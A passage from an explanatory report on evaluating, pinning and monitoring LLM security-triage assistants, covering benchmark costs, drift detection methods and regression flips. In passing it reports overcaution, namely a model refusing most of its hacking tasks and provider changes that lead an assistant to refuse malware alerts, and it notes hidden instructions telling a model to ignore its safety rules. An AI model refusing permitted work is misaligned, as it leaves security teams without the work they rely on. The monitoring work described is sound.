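| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | $3.44 | 79.5% | $1.31 |
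| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $6.76 | 94.1% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $5.79 | 86.4% | $1.45 |

In defence, Opus 4.8 ranks first on both score and cost. Among the other models, Luna rises from fifth on score to second on cost, while Sol falls from third to fifth. In attack, Sol has the lowest cost per solved challenge only because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and spent almost nothing on them, so cost per success is misleading without the success rate.

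The table also shows that skill at hacking is a poor guide to skill at investigation. GPT-5.5 solved the most hacking challenges but came sixth in defence.

Cost matters more the more often the company runs the model. In the threat-hunting benchmark, Black Hat MEA reports an average cost per hunt of $17.98 for Opus 4.6 and $0.19 for Gemini 3 Flash, which found about a third as many flags. At one hunt a day, Opus 4.6 costs as much as 18 minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. If the company ran a search of that size for each of its 10,000 daily alerts, it would pay about $180,000 a day with Opus 4.6 and $1,900 with Gemini 3 Flash.

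### From a public score to one company's system

A version that scores higher than another on one of these benchmarks may not do better on the company's alerts, because the company's logs, prompts, tools and base rate differ from the benchmark's.

AuditBench shows how easily different logs can change a ranking of models. On the developers' own recordings, Llama 4 Maverick judged every alert correctly, while GPT-5 mini missed three of the five attacks. On the DARPA data, both models caught every attack, but Llama 4 Maverick raised twice as many false alarms as GPT-5 mini. With so few attacks, some of this difference could be chance, but the ranking could also change again on the company's own logs.

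Which model performs better also depends on how the company prepares its logs. Anand and colleagues asked models to find how attackers had kept access. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five instances in the raw logs with no false alarms, but in a condensed version of the same logs it found four and raised eight false alarms. GPT-5 mini found two instances in the raw logs and four in the condensed version.

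Prompts can have a similar effect. In tests by Wu and colleagues with a shorter limit of 15 steps, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with a basic prompt and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.165. Adding advice to start from the alert tables raised GPT-4o's score to 0.273 and GPT-4o mini's to 0.290. A company that chose GPT-4o based on the first result and then improved the prompt would have had a lower score than with GPT-4o mini, at about 18 times the cost.

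Benchmarks also contain a far higher share of attacks than the alerts a SOC sees. In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are attacks, and about 84% of the alerts that Amazon's agent flagged as genuine were real attacks. With the same error rates at the example company, where only 20 of the 10,000 daily alerts are intrusions, the agent would catch about 19 of them but also flag about 2,650 harmless alerts. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be real attacks, and analysts would need about 450 hours a day to review them. The actual share could be higher, because Begimher and colleagues designed the benchmark's harmless cases to look suspicious, and many ordinary false alarms are easier to dismiss. Still, an agent whose benchmark results look comparable to a human analyst's could be unusable for filtering the company's alerts.

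The type of task can make an even larger difference. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in the Splunk investigation, while Opus 4.6 found 3.8% of the events in the threat hunt. Opus 4.8 is newer, but most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. The Splunk questions specify what to look for, and 23 of the 31 come with answers to earlier questions. They are also public and old, and Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without access to the logs. Neither score is a good estimate of how often a model would correctly judge an alert.

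Finally, a benchmark may test a different system from the one the company would run. Simbian, the vendor behind the threat-hunting benchmark, tested models with little supporting software. It argues that models need more support, such as information about the company's computers and users, and checks that stop an agent from ending its search early. Simbian sells a security operations platform, so it has a commercial reason to argue this. The argument is plausible, since better prompts alone changed the scores in ExCyTIn-Bench, but a model's failure without that support doesn't show that any vendor's product succeeds. SIR-Bench's results, by contrast, are for Amazon's complete agent, so they don't show how the same model would perform in another company's software.

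The same model name can refer to systems that behave differently. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol again after OpenAI verified their account in July 2026. It solved 87.2% of the hacking challenges, up from 9.4%, but its defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. They don't attribute the whole difference to verification, because the dates also differed and OpenAI's service may have changed. A company with a different type of account still can't assume that either set of scores applies to it.

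### Using public benchmarks and private tests

Deason and colleagues warn that their scores don't predict performance in a particular organisation, though they think the scores can indicate which of two systems reasons better about security. Anand and colleagues are more cautious and advise against ranking models on their benchmark without trying different prompts and log formats. Their own results varied with the log format. With condensed logs, both Gemini 2.5 models flagged most of the harmless chunks in both AuditBench datasets. With raw logs, which they tested only for recordings from Linux machines, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7 of 32 harmless chunks and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 2. A company that condenses its logs similarly has good reason to leave both models off a shortlist for triage, but the case against them is much weaker for a company that uses raw logs.

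A public benchmark is most useful when a company has ten candidate models, has time to test only three, and needs to choose which to test. The benchmark should resemble the job the model will do. For a triage assistant, AuditBench's alert task is more relevant than multiple-choice questions about malware. The company can also use the breakdown of benchmark results to design its own tests. If models generally struggle with lateral movement, those tests should include plenty of lateral movement cases.

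SIR-Bench may be too small to help a company choose between versions A and B, whose recall and false positive rates each differed by one percentage point in the earlier example. One point is about three of the benchmark's 319 harmless cases, and a different prompt could easily change the results on more cases than that. Public results may also come too late. Anand and colleagues published results for GPT-5 in 2026, months after its release in August 2025, and by then a company using it might already have switched to a newer model.

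A private test suite can run on the day version B comes out, with the company's own prompt, permissions, guardrail and store of past incidents. It can include harmless activity specific to the company, such as a nightly backup that looks like theft because it copies thousands of files. It can also show whether the assistant uses local knowledge, such as that a login from Brazil is normal for one employee and alarming for another.

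The company can use existing test methods. Wu and colleagues designed their method of linking alerts and generating questions from the links so that others could apply it to new logs. The company could also replay its past incidents in an isolated environment, as Begimher and colleagues did, and record what a good investigation should find. But a suite that contains only past incidents leaves out attacks the company has never experienced or noticed. Public datasets can fill some of that gap. AuditBench's logs and labels are freely available, so the company can test its whole system on them instead of relying on the published scores.

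## Detecting that a model has changed

The example company has tested version A and pinned it. The test results hold only while the model behind that name behaves as it did during the test, so the company needs a way to notice when that behavior changes.

### A change is not the same as a loss

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. Two different answers are therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) instead checks whether the distribution of outputs, meaning how likely each possible answer is, is the same at two different times for every prompt. This definition comes from Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, who named the problem model equality testing.

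Detecting that a model has changed doesn't show whether it has become worse. Suppose version A misses one of 20 real intrusions, and after an unannounced update the model misses a different one. Its recall is the same although its outputs have changed. An update can also reword every report without changing any verdict. If P = Q for every prompt, the model can't have become worse on a fixed set of alerts, but it may still catch fewer attacks if attackers have changed their methods.

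Checking whether a model has changed is much cheaper than measuring its performance, because the tester needs no correct answers and can use any prompt. Testing performance often enough to catch an unannounced change is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day.

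Security teams also have reason to care about changes that don't affect their scores, since someone may have made them without permission. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the third.

### What pinning guarantees

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing model ID. It releases any updated version under a new ID.

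Model names are easy to misread. Before the 4.6 generation of Claude, a pinned ID ended in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version. Anthropic has since dropped the dates, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned ID. A company that assumes every undated name is an alias would wrongly conclude that it had not pinned Opus 5.

OpenAI changes the models behind some of its undated names. For example, chat-latest points to the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June 2026. Customers may not have a fixed alternative to such a name. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user preferred gpt-5-chat-latest to GPT-5 for their work but found no way to pin it to a fixed version. Where dated versions exist, OpenAI advises customers to pin one and to build their own tests. Its guidance, reproduced in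 *Backward compatibility*, gives the example that the same messages could work differently in GPT-4o's May and August 2024 versions.

Providers still retire pinned versions. Anthropic advises customers who use Claude through a cloud platform not to rely on its emails, so they have to check which retirement dates apply on that platform.

The larger gap in the guarantee is that it does not cover the equipment and software that run the model. Anthropic fixes the weights but can change the router that sends requests to servers, the safety classifiers, and the sampling logic that picks each token. It says such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely explanation if a model with a stable ID starts to behave differently. Even a slightly stricter safety classifier could matter to a SOC, because the triage assistant might start refusing to process alerts about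 malware.

### Three faults behind unchanged names

Changes around a model can also do significant damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while customers kept requesting the same models by the same names.

On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

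A separate error on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. On the same day, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The system then sometimes dropped the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

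Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to its status report on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). Its benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. On Amazon's cloud service, for instance, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

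Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account suggests that these changes were deliberate. Deliberate changes would have affected customers in the same way. Pinning the model version would not have helped, and Anthropic's own tests missed the problem for weeks. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

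### How log-probability tracking works

A customer can monitor the model from outside. Chauvin and colleagues do this with the probabilities that some providers return alongside the text. Providers report them as logarithms, so a probability of 61% becomes about −0.5 and less likely tokens have lower values. The method has five steps:

1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and request one token of output with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
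2. Repeat the request, for example ten times. The values vary slightly even when the model is the same, because they depend on which other requests the server is processing and which machine handles them.
3. Collect a second set of responses later. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average the log-probability of each token within each set. The distance between the sets, S, is the average absolute difference between these means.
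5. Mix all 20 responses together, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which responses came first, so the real distance should be similar to the distances from random splits. The following invented example uses a response of only three tokens.

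| Token | Mean log-probability before | Mean log-probability after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "X" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "Hello" | −2.90 | −2.84 | 0.06 |

Here S is 0.11. If only two of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.002, and the model or something around it has probably changed.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most modifications, such as further training, alter weights throughout the model and so slightly shift its predictions for almost any input. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

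To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They made some by further training on 1 to 512 examples, some by removing weights, and some by adding random noise. They compared their method with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) in the table is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger distance than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

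| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions clearly differ in cost, but their intervals overlap, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. Log-probability tracking was also far better at detecting some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were removed, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of further training that uses fewer resources and changes the weights much less.

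The costs are for a tester who sends each prompt once an hour. A test with ten responses on each side therefore uses 20 hours of data, and a change may take several hours to show up.

### What the field study found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. An hourly test produces 8,760 results a year, so a threshold of p < 0.05 would cause about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint that never changed. The researchers instead compared each day's responses with the next day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule ignored many of the small changes that the method can detect.

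The study found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them. These models can change even though their weights are public, because each provider that hosts one chooses its own software and hardware and can modify the model.

The study found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints it covered. At the average rate there would have been about six changes, so OpenAI's service seems to have been more stable than most, at least in avoiding large shifts. However, the researchers did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a company that buys an OpenAI model through another provider can't assume that OpenAI's record applies. The study included no Anthropic endpoints, so it provides no evidence about Claude.

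Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because no provider confirmed any. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An alarm also doesn't show what changed. The cause could be a new model, a different graphics chip or an edited system prompt. At one provider, Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens. A company would have no reason to reject a model because of that.

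The main practical limit is access to log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers a single connection to hundreds of models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also block the method unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, so one-token requests failed.

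### Methods that need only the text

Other methods compare only the text of the answers, so they work with more providers. Model equality testing collects many answers to the same prompts at two times, then counts the character positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different times differ more than answers from the same time, the model has probably changed.

Comparing characters makes the method sensitive to trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the method to compare a Mistral model served by Hugging Face with their own copy, and it reported a difference in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, the method reported a difference in 21% of trials.

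Their own method is less easily misled but requires a trusted local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the copy. The tester uses the copy's predictions to score how expected the words in each answer are, then notes where the provider's answer ranks among the other 100. If the models are identical, the provider's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly.

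Each prompt is an ordinary question that the tester sends only once, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test and behave well just for it. The method reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was less reliable at detecting quantisation, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely. It often detected 4-bit versions, but neither it nor model equality testing could reliably detect the more precise 8-bit versions. The method also needs a local copy of the model, so it can't test closed models such as Claude and most GPT models.

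*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that needs neither log-probabilities nor a local copy of the model. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, which makes most prompts useless for detecting small changes. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny variations in the calculation determine which one the model outputs. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it then outputs the same token every time.

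The tester finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later checks the model with three requests per prompt. In tests on altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.88 at temperature zero for $67 a year, so its poor result in the earlier comparison was partly due to the settings.

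Over 23 days, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. One has an independent explanation in the public changelog of the provider Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion, so software that still requested the old name received answers from the new model.

The researchers found suitable prompts on up to 78% of the endpoints they searched, far more than the share that return log-probabilities. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. It also requires the tester to set the temperature, which some models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, can reject.

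*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that looks more practical for closed models. The tester asks a model five questions, 50 times each, that require it to choose from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the tester compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and two other models, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so daily checks of Sonnet 5.5, the most expensive of the four, would cost about $18 a year.

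The researchers designed this method to catch resellers that secretly substitute another model, and they tested detection on complete substitutions, so its ability to detect a small update is unknown. For some models, even minor configuration changes, such as a neutral system prompt, often trigger a detection. That is a nuisance for someone who only wants to identify the model, but a buyer of a finished security product may want to know that the vendor has edited the prompt.

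| Method | What the tester needs | New requests per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the provider | 10 | Few providers return them |
| Model equality testing | Text only | 250 | Insensitive to small changes, misled by formatting |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 | Open-weight models only |
| Near-tied prompts | Text and control of the temperature | 15 | Some models have no usable prompts |
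| Favourite choices | Text and stored answers from a trusted source | 250 | Researchers have not tested it on small updates |

### From an alarm to a full test

Chauvin and colleagues see their log-probability method as a cheap first check that triggers a closer investigation. If the example company's private test suite costs $50 to run, running it every hour would cost $438,000 a year, while running it once a month and once after each of two alarms would cost $700.

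The monitor should use the same provider, cloud platform and type of account as the triage assistant, because the faults of 2025 affected some platforms much more than others. It also helps to have two monitors, one that sends short prompts directly to the model and one that sends a few fixed alerts through the whole system, including the company's prompt, tools and guardrail. If only the second monitor raises an alarm, the cause is probably in the company's own configuration. If both do, the provider is the more likely cause. Buyers of a finished product may be able to use only the second monitor, because a tool that accepts only security alerts won't answer the short prompts.

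When an alarm goes off, the company should first repeat the check, which takes little effort and rules out a brief disturbance. It should then look through its own recent changes and the provider's changelog, but it shouldn't wait for an explanation before running the full test suite, because the assistant is still closing alerts. If the change looks large, analysts can review more of the closed alerts until the results are in.

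A monitor can miss a change, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a check with 15 requests had only about an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. Log-probability tracking might also have missed the fault that dropped the most probable token, because a fault in choosing tokens can leave the reported probabilities unchanged. The company using the model therefore also needs to run the full suite on a schedule and take analysts' complaints seriously. Anthropic says user reports helped it isolate the faults.

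After running the suite, the company can compare the results with those it stored for version A. An unchanged overall score is not enough to dismiss the alarm, because the system may now miss intrusions it used to catch and offset those misses with better results on other tests.

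## Regressions that average scores hide

Suppose the example company runs both versions of its triage assistant on the 500 real attacks in its private test suite. Version A catches 475 and version B catches 480, so recall rises from 95% to 96%. With these totals, version B could have missed anywhere from 0 to 20 of the attacks that version A caught. To find the actual number, the company has to compare the two versions case by case.

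### Counting flips

A regression is a loss, after a change, of something the system did correctly before. A negative flip is a single test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. In the example, the comparison gives these counts:

| | Version B catches | Version B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A catches | 463 | 12 | 475 |
| Version A misses | 17 | 8 | 25 |
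| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

Version B has 12 negative flips and 17 positive ones, which is why it catches five more attacks overall.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which in the example would give 12/475, or 2.5%. Dividing by all cases gives 12/500, or 2.4%. These rates are close only because version A was right so often. If an old version got 100 of 500 cases right and the new one got 50 of those wrong, the rate would be 50% by the first method and 10% by the second. Readers comparing published rates have to check the denominator, and some papers use both. The rate of changed outcomes counts flips in both directions, so in the example it is (12 + 17)/500, or 5.8%.

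The company should count flips on harmless alerts separately. For these alerts, a negative flip is one that version A closed and version B sends to an analyst. The company should also store version A's full output for every case, because it can't run version A again after the provider retires it.

### Changes of wording and changes of policy

Most outputs will differ between versions without any flip. Version A might write "likely stolen password, escalate" and version B "escalate: this login fits credential theft". If both pass the alert to an analyst with the same evidence, there is no regression. But if version B's report no longer mentions that the intruder created a new user account, that is a regression even though the verdict is correct. The company should therefore also score the evidence, as SIR-Bench does.

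Sometimes the right answer changes. Suppose the company decides in June that analysts must see every foreign login by a contractor. Version A closed the harmless ones, which was correct under the old rule, and version B flags them. A comparison using the old expected answers would count these as negative flips. The company should update the expected answers and score both versions again.

A provider may also change its policy so that a model refuses more requests, and consider this an improvement. If the assistant then refuses to judge malware alerts that it used to judge, that is still a regression for the company.

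### Where the losses fall

The 12 lost attacks matter more if they have something in common. A slice is a group of related test cases that the company scores separately. Suppose the suite has a slice of 40 credential theft cases that includes all 12 losses, while all 17 gains are in other types of attack.

| Slice | Cases | Version A catches | Version B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 40 | 38 (95%) | 26 (65%) |
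| All other attacks | 460 | 437 (95%) | 454 (99%) |
| Whole suite | 500 | 475 (95%) | 480 (96%) |

Version B is better at everything except credential theft, where it misses more than a third of the attacks. Its overall recall is higher only because credential theft makes up just 8% of the suite. If credential theft makes up more than about 11% of the company's real intrusions, version B catches fewer intrusions than version A. If it makes up half, version B catches about 16 of the 20 daily intrusions and version A catches 19.

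Slices are also useful because some mistakes do more harm than others. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed framework for judging deployed language models, point out that a badly rewritten sentence and an unauthorised action on a customer's account count equally in a single accuracy figure. They recommend setting a hard limit on the probability of each severe failure, so that gains elsewhere can't offset an increase in that failure. For the company, this could mean a separate limit on missed attacks against its critical servers.

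Real updates produce losses that cluster. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, gave an early description of the problem for language models that customers use through a provider's service. They tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on detecting toxic comments, with four prompts and two datasets, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. At least one previously correct answer became wrong in 87.9% of the comparisons where accuracy rose.

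One of their datasets consisted of GitHub discussions, of which 42.5% were toxic. About 90% of the regressions were on the toxic ones, so the updates mostly made the models worse at detecting toxicity. Severe toxicity and attacks on someone's code were also more common among the regressions than in the dataset as a whole. The models are old and the task isn't security, so the rates are weak evidence about current triage assistants. But moderation filters and alert filters do similar work, and an average score can hide the same kind of loss in both.

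Ma and colleagues argue that a regression test should fail when the score on a slice drops by more than a set amount. A test that fails on any single flip would fail after almost every update, and a test of the overall score would miss the credential-theft problem. The company can define slices by attack type, log source, language or server importance, and one case can belong to several. Small slices give imprecise scores, since each case in a slice of 40 is worth 2.5 percentage points. The company needs a separate statistical test to judge whether 12 losses against 17 gains could be due to chance.

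### Trying to predict which cases will flip

If the company could predict flips, it could send the risky alerts to an analyst or back to version A. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published a test of this idea on six updates of open-weight models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They used six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They based their main conclusions on five of the updates and treated the sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger.

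Negative flips were common even when scores rose. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly (29%). Some of those 365 earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and the old one got fewer than half of the questions right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that both models solved well, the new model missed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved (2.6%).

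The simplest warning signal Sheng and Lu tried was the new model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. Other signals compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much more likely the new model was than the old one to produce the new answer. They scored each signal by AUC, here the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a case that stayed correct.

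Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, its AUC was 0.42 for the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding a comparison of the two models' token probabilities raised the AUC by 0.34 for that update but lowered it by 0.14 for a Mistral update. These two changes are based on only 17 and 10 negative flips, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

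Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains why no signal worked everywhere. In their explanation, a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk, whereas a program can fail because of any line, and a model can write a faulty program fluently and confidently. Ma and colleagues had also found that confidence was a poor guide, since 63.8% of their regressions were on cases where the model gave the same answer in all 20 runs.

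Those AUC figures also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right, which nobody knows in live triage when an alert arrives. Without that information, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model is also unsure about many questions that the old one got wrong.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In one of three examples, this recovered 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In another, it recovered 31% but accuracy didn't change, because the old model got other cases wrong that the new one had got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company should expect to do worse.

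The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not use a separate reasoning phase, and none of the benchmarks involved security. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't give. So the example company can't rely on such a signal to find version B's weaknesses. It has to run labelled cases through both versions and see which results change.

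### Choosing which slices to retest

Running every case after every change can be slow, especially for an agent that takes many steps per case. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, present a method for deciding which slices to test first. They developed it for agents that repair software, using 500 real programming problems. It works as follows:

1. Run all the cases on the old version and extract ten measurements from the logs of each run, such as the share of steps that the agent spent testing its work.
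2. Use a search program to divide the cases into slices. The cases in a slice should have similar measurements, and the old version should have solved nearly all of them or nearly none. This produced 52 or 60 slices of 5 to 19 cases.
3. After a change, run between one and four cases from each slice on the new version.
4. Estimate from these samples which slices have become worse, using a model trained on earlier changes with known results. Put those slices at the top of the list, with the largest changes in behaviour first.

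The tester then runs the slices in that order until the time or money runs out.

Muse and colleagues tested this on two model changes and two prompt changes. They scored each ordering by how early the slices that had become worse appeared, and CASPER's ordering scored 7.7% to 49.5% better than a random one. The smallest gain came from sampling only one case per slice. They did not measure how much money or time the method saves. Sampling the 52 slices already takes 52 to 208 of the 500 runs, so the saving depends on how many slices the tester then runs in full.

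When Muse and colleagues switched the agent from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the share of problems it solved rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but it did worse on 7 of the 52 slices. One prompt change raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but the agent did worse on 12 of 60 slices. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because they counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure than before, and a slice in which the old version had solved every case could only stay the same or get worse.

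CASPER's slices group cases by how the agent behaved, so one slice could contain both credential theft and malware. These slices help find regressions cheaply, but a security team still needs slices by attack type to know which attacks the agent now handles worse. The team would also have to design new measurements for its own agent, such as the share of steps spent searching logs. This approach isn't worthwhile for the triage assistant, whose full test suite costs about $50 to run, but it could be for an investigation agent that needs an hour for each case.

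### Using flips to choose between releases

Flips can also help a company decide which of its own changes to keep. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent by repeatedly changing its prompts, code or tools. In each round, the system examines the agent's failures, builds one release candidate and runs it on the same cases as the current version. It then lists which cases flipped from fail to pass and which flipped from pass to fail. If too many flipped from pass to fail, it discards the candidate.

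In a test of an agent that uses software tools, the system accepted the first candidate, which fixed 38 cases and broke 4. It rejected the third, which fixed 42 and broke 28. The third candidate would have raised the overall score, but it broke 4% of the cases that had worked before. The system also checks whether the fixes address the problem the change was meant to solve. This was true of 74% of the first candidate's fixes but only 41% of the third's.

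Zhang also ran the system without this check on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Over the whole run, the accepted releases broke 95 cases, compared with 18 when the check was used, and four of the releases exceeded a preset limit on losses. The final score was 35.0% without the check and 34.2% with it, but Zhang reports 35.5% for the full system elsewhere, so the check may not have lowered the score. That it prevented releases with many losses is less surprising, since it was designed to reject them.

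Zhang sets no universal limit on losses, and a limit for web tasks would not suit a SOC. The accepted releases in the tool test broke at most 0.7% of the cases that had worked before, well below version B's 2.5%. But AgentDevel can discard a candidate and build another, whereas the company can keep version A only until the provider retires it. The company therefore needs its own rule for accepting updates, which "Deciding whether to accept an update" covers.

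### When a better model breaks another control

In an interaction regression, a new component works well by itself but breaks another part of the system that the company had adjusted to the old component. Ma and colleagues measured an example with prompts. In one of their datasets, a detailed prompt gave the best accuracy with each of the four older models. With the newest model it reached 73.3%, while a simple prompt with two examples reached 82.0%. A developer who had carefully chosen the detailed prompt would have had the less accurate one after the update.

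A change in output format can cause more serious trouble. Suppose the company has an investigation agent that can disable accounts, and a filter that holds such actions until a person approves them. The filter searches the agent's text for lines that start with "ACTION:". A new model makes better decisions but sends its tool calls in a separate data field. The filter finds no such lines, so the agent disables accounts without approval.

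Testing the model alone would show an improvement, and testing the filter on stored outputs from the old model would show that it still works perfectly. Only testing the new model and the filter together would reveal the failure.

Formats do change in this way. The software repair agent in Muse and colleagues' study originally had to write exactly one command per response, inside a specially marked block of text. Its developers later switched to tool calls and allowed several per response, which was the prompt change that raised the share of solved problems to 62.4%. Muse and colleagues needed separate programs to read the two versions' logs. They did not study security filters, but a filter that looked for the marked block would have stopped finding commands, and one that checked only the first command would have missed any others.

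The triage assistant can fail in the same way without any dangerous tools. Suppose the software that reads its verdicts closes any alert without the word "ESCALATE" in capitals. If a new model writes "Escalate" instead, the software will close the alert for every intrusion the model detects. It is safer to send every unreadable output to an analyst. The company should also count these outputs, because a sudden rise after an update suggests that the format has changed. To test the filter, the company can make the agent request a forbidden action in a test environment and check that it is blocked.

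When two components change at once, such as a model and a filter, the company can test all four combinations of old and new. If only the combination of the new model and the new filter fails, the problem is in how the two interact.

### Constraining the update of a company's own classifier

A company that trains its own classifier, such as a phishing filter, can try to prevent regressions while it updates the model. Training on new attacks can make the model worse at recognising old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Common remedies, such as mixing old examples into the new training data, reduce forgetting but don't guarantee a minimum level of performance.

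Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead limit how far the weights can move. The company first chooses the highest error rate δ that it will accept on the old task. The method then looks for a region T around the current weights in which every possible setting θ′ of the weights satisfies:

Expected error of θ′ on the old task ≤ δ

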